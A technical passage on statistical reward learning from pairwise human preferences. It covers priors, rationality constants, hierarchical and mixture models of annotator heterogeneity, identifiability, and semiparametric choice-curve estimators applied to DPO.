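Suppose a baseline response has a fixed value of 0, and another option wins 80% of its comparisons with it. Without a prior, the inferred value of the option is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With a standard normal prior (τ = 1) and n comparisons, the posterior peaks where

n × ( 0.8 − logistic(r) ) = r

The table gives the solution for different amounts of data, and for some other records and priors. The last column shows the results of adding one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against the baseline. This method comes from *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) and is equivalent to using a logistic prior.

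| Record against the baseline | No prior | Normal prior, τ = 1 | Normal prior, τ = 2 | One extra win and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wins in 5 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 40 wins in 50 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| 400 wins in 500 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 35 wins in 50 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 5 wins in 5 | infinite | 1.18 | 2.13 | 1.79 |

The standard normal prior halves the estimate when there are 5 comparisons but has a negligible effect when there are 500. The prior supplies 47% of the information in the first row, 10% in the second and 1% in the third, as measured by the curvature of the log posterior at its peak.

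The prior loses its influence because it enters the posterior only once, while every comparison contributes another factor. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) uses this fact to prove that the posterior converges to the true reward as Boltzmann-rational teachers answer more random questions, if the analyst knows their rationality constants. As comparisons accumulate, their factors shrink the odds of a wrong candidate against the true one. For example, if the true value is 1.39, about 36 comparisons would typically outweigh a prior that made 0 a thousand times as probable as 1.39.

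A wrong link function, by contrast, distorts the likelihood of every comparison. If people follow the normal curve with s = 1, an option that wins 80% of the time is worth 0.84 more than the alternative. An analyst who assumes the logistic curve with the same s will converge on 1.39.

Even a strict prior can keep its influence as data accumulate if the developer applies the penalty carelessly. Suppose the developer averages the loss over comparisons, as is common, and adds a fixed penalty of 0.1 × r². The estimate then satisfies 0.8 − logistic(r) = 0.2r, which doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, n. It is 0.68 with either five comparisons or five million. In Bayesian terms, the developer has narrowed the prior at the same rate as the data accumulated.

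### Where the choices provide little information

An option that won all five of its comparisons has no finite estimated score without a prior. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* points out that this happens whenever the network of wins is not strongly connected, meaning that some options cannot be linked to others by a chain of wins. It traces the problem to maximum likelihood's implicit uniform prior over all numbers, which places nearly all its weight on enormous values.

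A better prior produces a finite estimate, but the size of that estimate then depends mostly on the prior. Five wins in five comparisons give an estimate of 1.18 with τ = 1, 2.13 with τ = 2, and 0.48 with τ = 0.5. The choices show that the option is probably better than the baseline but provide little information about how much better. If nobody has compared an option, its estimate is the prior mean of 0, which ranks it above every option that loses even slightly more often than it wins. Sharing features between responses reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a feature never differs between the two responses in a comparison, the prior sets its weight to zero, as if people did not care about it.

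Shrinkage can rank options in the wrong order when some have more data than others. Under the standard normal prior, an option that wins 4 of 5 comparisons has an estimated value of 0.68, while one that wins 35 of 50 has an estimated value of 0.77. If these win rates match the true probabilities, the true values are 1.39 and 0.85, so the first option should rank higher.

This mistake is reasonable for a single pair, because four wins in five are weak evidence and, under the prior, the two options are almost equally likely to be better. A developer who uses only the two estimates discards that uncertainty. The harm is greater when the rarely compared options have something in common. If annotators see 50 comparisons for each common kind of answer and 5 for each rare kind, the model pulls all the good rare answers down towards the average and all the bad ones up.

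A wider prior would fix the order in this case, giving 1.08 and 0.83, but it also assigns higher values to options that win by luck, so no single width prevents both mistakes. Among 1,000 options exactly as good as the baseline, about 31 will win all five of their comparisons, and with τ = 2 each of those gets a value of 2.13.

### Experiments that change the prior

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2020) tested how well inference recovers from a bad prior. The researchers filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi earn or lose money for them. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. A neural network learned to guess from people's faces which event had occurred. Bayes' rule then converted its guesses into a probability for each way of assigning the three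 rewards to the three kinds of object.

The researchers started this inference from six priors and repeated each test 100 times on held-out reactions. One prior was uniform. The others gave a chosen probability to the correct ranking, to its reverse, or to a ranking that swapped only the roadblock and the parked car. With enough reactions, the inference recovered the correct ranking from four of the six priors. The hardest prior to overcome put 90% probability on the swapped ranking.

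That prior was wrong about only one thing, but the reactions provided little evidence on it because people's faces looked much the same after small and large losses. The prior made the swapped ranking 45 times as probable as the correct one, and overcoming those odds takes many observations when each is only weak evidence for the correct ranking. So a prior that is nearly right can be hard to correct. Cui and colleagues conclude that the inference is sensitive to the prior and recommend a uniform one unless there is a reason to prefer another. That makes sense for a short list of rankings, but for numerical rewards a uniform prior makes the estimate infinite after five wins in five.

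In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) studied choices made by language models and found less sensitivity to the prior. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided how to handle insurance claims and chose between gambles, each at five temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Helzner estimated how much the rationality constant changed per unit of temperature. He then repeated the analysis with the prior on the constant shifted down, shifted up and widened.

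| Model and task | Change in the constant, original prior | Range over all four priors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −30.7 to −22.6 |
| GPT-4o, gambles | −38.4 | −44.8 to −36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −4.2 to −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gambles | −15.0 | −17.0 to −14.0 |

The wider prior changed the magnitudes most, but no prior changed a sign. GPT-4o's decline was clear under every prior, while Claude's was too uncertain to establish under any of them. Changing the prior in this way is also a useful routine check on a fitted model.

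The result is reassuring only for quantities that the data are informative about. The choices narrowed the uncertainty about the constant to around a third of its original width, so the prior supplied roughly a tenth of the information, about as much as in the example with 40 wins in 50. But Helzner also found that realistic amounts of data hardly narrow the uncertainty about a chooser's beliefs and utilities. A reward model is supposed to infer utilities, and the test did not vary the prior on them.

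### A wrong constant with one source and with several

With a single source of choices and no prior, a wrong β only rescales the reward. With a prior, it can do more. If u = βr is the reward in units of log-odds, the penalised loss becomes

−( sum over comparisons of log logistic( u(preferred) − u(rejected) ) ) + (1/2β²τ²) × ( sum over options of u(option)² )

Doubling the assumed β has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the width of the prior. With τ = 1 and β = 1, the option with 35 wins in 50 ranks first, by 0.77 to 0.68. If β is 2 instead, the option with 4 wins in 5 ranks first, by 0.54 to 0.41. So when data are scarce and uneven, the assumed β can determine the ranking even though all the choices come from one source.

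The problem is worse when the data come from several sources, because a wrong rationality constant can then put options in the wrong order even with unlimited data and no prior. Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 1.5 and C is worth 0. Careful annotators with β = 2 compare A with C, and hurried annotators with β = 1 compare B with C. A beats C 88% of the time, and B beats C 82% of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 1 for everyone infers values of 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, and so wrongly ranks A above B. Using the correct β for each group, the analyst would infer the true values from the same data.

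Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their choice probabilities, with a separate constant for each kind. The constants then act as weights. When several sources judge the same pair and there is no prior, the fitted reward of A is higher than that of B exactly when

sum over sources of β × ( votes for A − votes for B ) > 0

If careful annotators vote 7 to 3 for A and hurried ones vote 13 to 7 for B, giving both groups the same rationality constant puts B ahead, because A's net vote is 4 − 6 = −2. If the careful annotators' constant is three times as large, A's weighted net vote is 3 × 4 − 6 = 6, and A is ahead. With enough votes, both groups would favour the better option, so these weights matter most when votes are few.

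### Fitting the constant to known rewards

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, compared fixed and fitted values of the rationality constant β. Simulated people guided an agent across a grid of coloured tiles by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or stopping the agent partway. To fit β, the researchers collected feedback on four known reward functions and chose the value that best explained it. They then inferred an unknown reward from only five pieces of feedback. All the reward functions had the same overall size, so the inferred reward could not grow or shrink to compensate for a wrong β.

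The default of β = 1 did significantly worse than the fitted constant when people were noisier than that value implies, but the resulting behaviour was hardly any worse when they were more reliable. The fitted constant performed about as well as the true one.

The asymmetry comes from how much weight the model gives to mistakes. Suppose someone picks the worse of two options whose true values differ by 1. If the rationality constant β is 1, this choice favours a reward function that is indifferent between the options over the true one by 1.9 to 1. If β is 5, it does so by 75 to 1. Overestimating reliability can therefore make a single mistake strong evidence against the true reward function. Underestimating it leaves the posterior too spread out, but if people make no mistakes, the true reward function still fits best. For this reason, Ghosal and colleagues advise erring towards a lower β.

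Fitting the rationality constant β also helped with some systematic biases, although no value of β describes them correctly. When simulated people were both short-sighted and too focused on extreme rewards, a system trained with the default β missed 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour. It missed 11% with a fitted β and 5% with an exact model of the biases. But fitting did not help when people overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because the best β varied across reward functions and a value fitted to known rewards worked poorly for unknown ones.

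When the system could choose which type of feedback to request, the rationality constants (β) also affected its choice. Even if people are equally rational in every type, demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when β is high and less informative when β is low, because an erratic demonstrator has many uninformative routes to choose from. In one simulation where demonstrations were almost random (β = 0.1) and comparisons highly reliable (β = 10), correct constants mattered mainly for deciding what to request. They mattered more for interpreting the feedback when demonstrations were the most reliable type and the default overstated the reliability of every type.

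The researchers also tested seven people. They made demonstrations difficult by moving the agent six steps a second and letting it keep sliding if the person did nothing. For each of five reward functions, they fitted β to a person's feedback on the other four. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and from a mixture of feedback types that the system selected (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

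Seven people is a small sample, and the method is hard to apply outside the laboratory. The experimenters could fit β because they told participants which reward function to pursue. A developer who wants to learn what annotators value usually doesn't know their reward function. The developer could assign one, but annotators may be more or less consistent when following it than when expressing their own values.

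Jeon and colleagues examined a different rationality constant, which describes how well people choose the type of feedback to give. If someone can either correct a robot's path or switch it off, switching it off suggests that no correction would have been good enough. In simulations on a grid with lava, a robot that made such inferences learned more if people chose the type of feedback sensibly, but if they chose it at random, the robot's beliefs became badly distorted and it behaved worse. When people were at least moderately sensible, a wrong value for the constant had very little effect on the robot's beliefs. These results agree with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating people's rationality is more dangerous than underestimating it, but they provide no evidence about how a wrong constant affects ordinary comparisons.

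### Lowering the constant where bias is likely

One constant per source still treats all of an annotator's choices as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a separate constant for each comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as clinging to a first impression. The constant is then

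β = logistic( k × (θ − D) )

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. If k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

The researchers tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. For each question they paired the correct answer with a biased one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train a language model.

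| Constant used in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model before this training | 42.4% |
| Fixed (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0) or random | about 1.7% |
| Lowered where the judge suspected bias | 67.6% |

Every fixed constant failed, as one would expect, because under the voting rule above the correct answer wins only if the votes for it have a β more than three times as large as the votes for the biased answer. The judge made this possible by discounting votes according to which answer the annotator had chosen.

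This also means that the new β no longer measures reliability in the Boltzmann sense. Under any positive β, people choose the better option at least half the time, and these simulated annotators did not. If β depends on which answer the person picks, the probabilities of the two choices generally do not add up to one. In practice, the method adds the judge's opinion about which answer is better to the annotators' votes. Horter and colleagues make β depend on the chosen answer because lowering it for a whole question would also discount the annotators who avoided the bias.

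The results therefore depend on how well the judge recognises each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it consistently gave the opposite of the right answer. All the biased votes were simulated, and the judge could be checked because the questions had known answers. Many questions about what people value have no known answer, and if the judge misclassified an unusual preference as a bias, the method would remove that preference from the reward. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, and defend the method as a correction only for situations in which psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally.

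## Hierarchical models that estimate the prior from the population

A developer who fixes a prior over people's reward functions has to guess what most people value and how much they differ. A hierarchical model instead estimates the prior from everyone's choices. If nearly everyone else prefers short answers, for example, someone who has made only two choices probably does too. The model still gives each person a separate reward function, which avoids the harm done by pooling people who disagree.

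### The model in full

Suppose again that rewards are weighted sums of features and that d holds the feature differences between two responses, but now each person i has separate weights wᵢ. The model has three levels:

P(person i picks the first response) = logistic( wᵢ·d )

wᵢ ~ Normal( μ, Σ )

μ ~ Normal( 0, s² ) and Σ ~ Inverse-Wishart( ν, V )

where "~" means "has the distribution". The first level is a Bradley-Terry model for one person. The second describes the population: μ holds the average weights, and Σ records how much each weight varies between people and which weights tend to go together. The third is a prior on the population. The inverse-Wishart is a standard distribution for Σ, in which V sets the spread that the analyst expects and ν sets how firmly. Bayes' rule then gives

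P(all wᵢ, μ, Σ given the choices) ∝ P(μ) P(Σ) × product over people of [ P(wᵢ given μ, Σ) × product over i's choices of P(choice given wᵢ) ]

Economists call the first two levels a mixed logit. If they know nothing about an individual, they predict that person's choice by averaging the logistic probability over the population, which *logitr* (2022), a software paper, describes as a weighted average of ordinary logit probabilities. *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation* (2026) cites a result by McFadden and Kenneth Train that a mixed logit can approximate any random-utility model. The approximation requires a population distribution of the right shape, but analysts usually assume a normal one.

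### How much one person's choices count

Take a single number, the value w that a person puts on an option relative to a baseline. The person has compared the two n times and chosen the option in a share p of them. Their own choices suggest a value of ŵ = log(p/(1−p)), and the variance of this estimate is roughly v = 1/(n p(1−p)). If the population has mean μ and variance τ², the log of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

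−(w − ŵ)² / 2v − (w − μ)² / 2τ²

Setting its slope to zero gives the peak:

estimate = λ ŵ + (1 − λ) μ, where λ = τ² / (τ² + v)

Statisticians call this partial pooling. The weight λ on a person's own choices rises with the number of those choices and with how much preferences vary across the population. If everyone is alike, λ is 0 and the model pools everyone's choices, while if people have nothing in common, λ is close to 1 and the model estimates each person's preferences separately.

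Suppose the population mean is −1, so most people prefer the baseline, and two people each choose the option 80% of the time. One has made 5 comparisons and the other 100. Estimated from their own choices alone, the value is 1.39 for both, but v is 0.06 for the person with 5 comparisons and 1.25 for the person with 100.

| Spread of the population, τ | Weight on own choices, n = 5 | Estimate, n = 5 | Weight on own choices, n = 100 | Estimate, n = 100 |
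|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | −0.60 | 80% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 44% | 0.06 | 94% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.82 | 98% | 1.35 |

The approximation is rough for 5 comparisons. With τ = 1, the exact peak is 0.22 instead of 0.06.

This is the same kind of shrinkage as under a fixed prior, but the data now determine how strong it is and toward what value. Suppose people who have each made 100 such comparisons have separate estimates with a variance of 1.06. If chance accounts for 0.06 of that, the remaining 1.00 is an estimate of τ². Data from a thousand people with 5 comparisons each can be enough to estimate μ and τ quite well, even though 5 comparisons reveal little about any one person's preferences.

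Without pooling, a reward model can learn hardly anything from a few comparisons. *EXACT* (2026) tested separate reward models for ten users in the PRISM data set, who had about 20 comparisons each. With three different underlying language models, these reward models picked the preferred response 55%, 59% and 50% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Fitting the model

The posterior has no simple formula, so analysts approximate it. One method, sampling, draws weights for each person given the current μ and Σ, draws a new μ and Σ given everyone's weights, and repeats this thousands of times. Another maximises a simulated likelihood, which replaces the average over the population with an average over random draws from it. Variational methods are faster. They assume that each person's posterior has a simple shape, such as a normal curve, and adjust its mean and width to match the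 true posterior as closely as possible.

If the population consists of a few types instead of a continuous spread, the usual method is expectation-maximisation. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply it to DPO and alternate two steps. The first computes the probability that person i belongs to type k:

γᵢₖ = ηₖ × P(i's choices given type k) / sum over types l of [ ηₗ × P(i's choices given type l) ]

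where ηₖ is the current estimate of type k's share of the population. The second step sets each share to the average of these probabilities, and retrains the model for each type on everyone's choices, weighted by γᵢₖ.

Suppose one type of person picks the longer response 80% of the time and the other type picks it 20% of the time. The first type is 64 times as likely as the second to pick it in exactly 4 of 5 comparisons. If the types are equally common, someone who does this has a 98% probability of being the first type. If only a tenth of people are the first type, the probability is 88%.

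### Versions for language models

The simplest version lets people differ only in reliability. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives annotator u a reliability γᵤ and models the probability of choosing A over B as F( γᵤ (r(A) − r(B)) ). It updates the values and the reliabilities in turn, and proves that, when annotators differ in reliability and F is the right curve, this estimates the values more precisely than assuming equal reliability. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) gives each annotator an offset as well as a reliability, and uses the model to turn 657 annotations by eight clinicians into preferences among the possible answers to 57 ambiguous psychiatric questions. With a non-zero offset, however, the probabilities of choosing A and of choosing B do not add up to one.

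Reliability can be hard to fit. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the loss is generally not convex in the rewards and reliability parameters together, so the fitted values may depend on where the search starts. A more serious problem is that the model still assumes everyone shares one set of values. If eight annotators always choose A and two always choose B, the best fit gives the two dissenters a reliability near zero and ignores them. Xie and colleagues attribute disagreement in their examples, such as judging how demanding a delivery route is, to differences in expertise. Ignoring the dissenters may be right in those cases, but it is wrong if they want something different from the majority.

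A second version describes each user by a short list of latent numbers, which the model learns along with the reward function. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) takes this approach, using a variational method. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, learned 16 numbers for each of 21 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, then divided the annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a single model, but all three results are so close to guessing that the gain means little.

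Mixtures of types have produced somewhat clearer results. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 training users from four countries, each answering 32 opinion questions according to polls in that country. Their method had to infer the types from the users' choices. For each country, they then evaluated the resulting model that suited it best.

| Accuracy | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
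|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Mixture, countries unknown | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Separate models, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

Britain, the smallest group, gained most from the mixture, while Indonesia and Mexico lost a little. The mixture had little room to improve on the single model, since even the models that used each user's country averaged only 1 percentage point more. People within a country disagree, and the simulation redrew their answers at random for every question, so a user's country explained only a small part of their choices.

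The most recent approach avoids retraining for each new person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on comparisons by many people whose preference weights come from a population distribution. The transformer then takes a new person's comparisons as part of its input and predicts their next choice. What it has learned about the population serves as the prior.

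Sun, Xu and Wei prove that their transformer's estimate of a person's weights can stay biased however many comparisons it reads. The transformer subtracts the rejected response's features from the chosen one's, averages these differences over the person's comparisons, and applies a fixed linear map to the average. With one feature that always differs by 1, the average is 0.46 for a true weight of 1, 0.76 for a weight of 2 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. A map that gives the correct answer for a weight of 1 multiplies by 2.16, so it estimates the weight of 2 as 1.65 and the weight of 4 as 2.09. Sun, Xu and Wei conclude that binary choices are not enough and add response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. But their proof covers only a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, and ordinary logistic regression would recover the weights from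 the same choices if they were numerous and varied enough.

### When the population has a different shape

The main objection to hierarchical models is that they only move the fixed assumption up a level. The data determine the mean and spread of preferences in the population, but the analyst still chooses the shape of the distribution.

Suppose 80% of people value a detailed answer at 2 relative to a brief one, and the other 20% value it at −2. With plenty of data, the best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6. This distribution peaks at 1.2 and implies that 37% of people have a mild preference, between −1 and 1, but nobody in the population has either the peak value or a mild preference.

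The following table shows what happens to someone in the minority who chooses the brief answer every time.

| Comparisons so far | Estimate, normal population (true value −2) | Probability of being in the minority, if the model has the two true types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.05 | 65% |
| 2 | −0.61 | 93% |
| 5 | −1.38 | over 99.9% |

After two comparisons, the normal model still estimates only a mild preference for this person. For someone in the majority who has chosen the detailed answer twice, the estimate is 1.88, close to the true value of 2. After ten consistent choices, the minority member's estimate reaches −1.96. The distortion therefore mainly affects members of the minority with little data.

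Analysts sometimes choose other distributions to reflect their beliefs about people's preferences. *logitr* gives the example of a lognormal distribution, under which everyone dislikes higher prices. This assumption can help when data are scarce, but it prevents the model from identifying anyone who likes higher prices, even with unlimited data.

The usual reply to the objection is to estimate the shape from the data too. A finite mixture does this by combining several types or several normal distributions. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) places many possible weights on a grid and estimates the share of people at each point, without assuming a shape. It tests this method on simulated populations with normal, lognormal and two-peaked tastes. The estimated distributions were generally more accurate when the grid points were unevenly spaced, so the estimates still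 depend on the choice of grid.

A Dirichlet process removes the need to fix the number of types. Under its prior, after n people, the next person starts a new type with probability a/(a + n), and otherwise joins an existing type with probability proportional to its size. The expected number of types among 1,000 people is about 7 when a = 1 and about 27 when a = 5. *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice* (2018) applies this to simulated populations with one to three peaks, in which 2,000 people each make eight choices.

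This flexibility has drawbacks. Each type needs enough data to estimate its own rewards, and the estimate for someone with few recorded choices still depends on the assumed a and on the distribution from which new types are drawn. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum, and that expectation-maximisation is sensitive to its starting point. For language models, having several types can also require training and storing several large networks.

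A flexible population distribution also does not protect against a wrong model of individual choices. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) reports fitting a mixed logit to simulated choices whose noise did not follow the Gumbel distribution that the logit model assumes. The fit did not reliably recover average tastes, and it could attribute variation in the noise to variation in taste. A hierarchical reward model with the wrong link function may likewise infer disagreement between people that does not exist.

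### Prior settings in market research

Market researchers have used hierarchical models since the 1990s for conjoint analysis, in which people choose between hypothetical products with different attributes. Their experience shows that the model's third level, the prior on the population's spread, can matter in practice.

Orme and Williams (2016), in *What Are the Optimal HB Priors Settings for CBC and MaxDiff Studies?*, examined about 50 data sets, most of them commercial. Both worked for Sawtooth Software, which sells software for fitting these models. For each data set they tried 25 combinations of the prior variance and how strongly the model enforces it, and measured how often the fitted weights predicted choices they had held back. The software's default settings were not optimal for any data set, though the best setting would rarely match the default exactly, and for several data sets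 the choice made almost no difference. The largest relative gain among studies with few attributes was about 6%. They also describe an earlier analysis of one sparse data set, in which better settings raised accuracy from 61.8% to 65.1%.

The best prior variance ranged from 0.1 to over 1 and tended to be lower for products with more attributes. Where each person had made around 50 choices, only extreme settings had much effect. Orme and Williams recount a 2001 study in which the default hierarchical model predicted individuals' choices worse than a single pooled model in four of nine data sets. Later work on two of those data sets reversed the result by using a smaller prior variance and giving it more weight. Estimating the prior from the population is therefore not always better than ignoring differences between people.

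### The data needed to tell people apart

Standard preference data sets often record one isolated comparison after another, without saying who made them. Chidambaram and colleagues give a short proof that this is not enough. Suppose half the population has weights w and the other half has the opposite weights, −w. The share choosing the first response is then

½ logistic(w·d) + ½ logistic(−w·d) = ½

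for every pair and for every w. A population that is bitterly divided over politics, one that is divided over length, and one that is indifferent to everything would all produce the same data.

Strong assumptions can sometimes substitute for richer data. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the population consists of exactly two Bradley-Terry types, isolated comparisons among at least five options determine both types' values, apart from exceptional cases like the one above. This is plausible because five options give ten choice shares for nine unknowns (four value differences for each type and the share of one type). Four options give only six shares for seven unknowns. But the result relies entirely on the logistic curve and on there being two types, which are the assumptions in doubt.

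Repeated questions, which can help to rank options by average value, also measure how much people differ. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code the two answers to a question as +1 and −1 and show that

(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person disagrees with themselves) = ½ × (variance between people's average answers)

In the population with the 80/20 split, two random people disagree 40% of the time, while one person contradicts their own earlier answer 21% of the time. If everyone had the same values, both rates would be 40%. The method assumes the second answer is independent of the first, so people who remember and repeat their first answer will look more firmly divided than they are. Saravanan and colleagues also show that letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference, which a forced choice hides.

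The two questions need not be the same. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that developers can ask about any combination of feature differences. One comparison per person then identifies the population's average weights but not their spread, while two per person identify the whole distribution. For example, if people disagree about length, their answer to one question about length predicts their answer to the next. One comparison is also enough to identify the distribution if people say whether their preference is strong. Single comparisons can identify the average here, despite the earlier result that such data cannot reveal which option has the higher average value, because the paper gives every person's weights the same overall size. This rules out a majority with mild preferences facing a minority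 with strong ones.

Asking each person to choose among three options can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one without a second question. Suppose three responses have lengths of −1, 0 and 1. If half of people give length a weight of 2 and half give it −2, the shares choosing each response are 44%, 12% and 44%. If everyone is indifferent to length, each response gets a third. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem that, with sufficiently varied options, one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weights in a logit model. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that, with normal disturbances, choices of the best of three responses can reveal whether people who like one response also tend to like another, which pairwise choices cannot.

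Training on choices among three options has brought only modest practical gains so far. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. For the two opposites, models trained on choices between two options were 52% and 55% accurate. Training on choices among three raised both figures to 58%, still far below the 76% and 77% reached when the researchers knew everyone's type. Using three options also makes the results depend more on the shape of the noise. Reversing the skew of the Gumbel disturbances changes choices among three options but not choices between two, because the difference between two disturbances is logistic either way.

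Data sets that identify annotators tend to have many people or many choices per person, but not both. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public one in which people rate several responses to the same prompt and also state their preferences in a survey. It covers more than a thousand people, but with only about 20 comparisons each. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) removes people with fewer than 50 comparisons from the Reddit summary data, which leaves 40 people with about 3,750 comparisons per person. That many comparisons is enough to estimate each person's values in some detail, but 40 people are too few to establish how values are distributed across a population, or to find a type of person who makes up 2% of it.

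## Estimating the choice curve instead of assuming it

A hierarchical model learns how people's values vary, but the analyst still picks the curve that turns each person's reward differences into choices. Since the 1970s, econometricians have developed methods that recover the weights in a reward function without picking a curve. Most are semiparametric. They still assume that choices depend only on a reward difference, but use the data to determine how.

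The case for estimating the choice curve is strongest when the reward model is a neural network. If rewards are linear in their features and the features have the right distribution, assuming the wrong curve is guaranteed to change only the scale of the inferred values. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so the developer has to guess the curve correctly or estimate it.

### Four estimators from econometrics

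Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and an analyst is deciding between two sets of weights, P and Q. For each of five choices, the table shows the first response's reward minus the second's under P and under Q.

| Comparison | Response chosen | Difference under P | Difference under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | First | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 3 | Second | 0.3 | 3.0 |
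| 4 | First | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | First | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Charles Manski's maximum score method, from 1975, selects the weights that most often give the chosen response the higher reward. By this measure, P and Q tie at three choices out of five. The method assumes only that people pick the better response more than half the time, so it allows some pairs to be harder to judge than others. Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator works on the same principle.

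Treating P and Q as tied leaves out useful evidence. P's two misses are on pairs that it rates almost equal, while Q's are on the pairs that it rates most unequal. If the same rising curve applies to every pair, people should seldom choose a much worse option, so these choices favour P.

Stephen Cosslett's 1983 method uses this evidence by fitting a new curve for each candidate. The analyst sorts the comparisons by predicted difference and writes 1 where the person chose the first response and 0 elsewhere. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the analyst averages the two, then keeps merging neighbouring groups in the same way until the sequence never falls. For P, the sorted values 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. For Q, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 becomes ½, ½, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔. Among curves that never fall, these make the observed choices most probable under each candidate, with log-likelihoods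 of −1.39 for P and −3.30 for Q. Statisticians call fitting the best curve for each candidate "profiling out" the curve.

Aaron Han's 1987 rank correlation method matches every comparison in which the person chose the first response with every comparison in which they chose the second, and checks whether the predicted difference is larger in the former. It does this without constructing a curve. Of the six matches here, P gets five right and Q gets two.

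Roger Klein and Richard Spady's 1993 method estimates the curve by local averaging. It predicts each choice by calculating how often people chose the first response in other comparisons with similar predicted differences, giving closer comparisons more weight. The analyst uses this share as the choice probability in the usual likelihood and finds the weights that maximise it. Near the right weights, small errors in the estimated curve have almost no effect on the estimated weights, and in large samples the method is as precise as any can be when the curve is unknown. But because the estimated curve can fall as well as rise, reversing the sign of every weight fits equally well, so the analyst has to determine the sign separately.

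For linear rewards, the error of the maximum score method shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, while the error of Han's method shrinks with the square root. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as much data with maximum score and 100 times as much with Han's method. Kallus explains that maximum score tests the predicted differences only against zero, while Han's method tests them against one another. Han's method thus averages over many thresholds, which smooths out the jumps in the objective.

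### The curve implied by the best policy

Kallus adapts the last three of these methods to language models. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average divergence from the reference policy stays within a budget, κ. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best policy π implies a reward for each response by the same formula as in DPO, except that λ is now whatever number uses up the budget exactly. Subtracting one response's reward from another's gives

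r(A) − r(B) = λ t(A, B)

where t(A, B) = log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − log( π(B) / π_ref(B) )

and π_ref is the reference policy. If people choose A with probability G(r(A) − r(B)), for some unknown rising curve G, then

P(A over B) = G( λ t(A, B) ) = Ψ( t(A, B) )

The unknown curve Ψ can absorb the unknown λ. This leaves the econometricians' problem, with a language model's parameters in place of feature weights. Each choice depends on the best policy only through one number, t, and the developer doesn't have to specify the curve that relates t to the choice. DPO is the special case in which the developer assumes the curve is logistic. Kallus derives the same structure for a wide family of divergences, with another function in place of the logarithm.

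The derivation requires that the language model be able to express the best policy and that the same curve apply to every prompt and every pair of responses.

### What a third response adds

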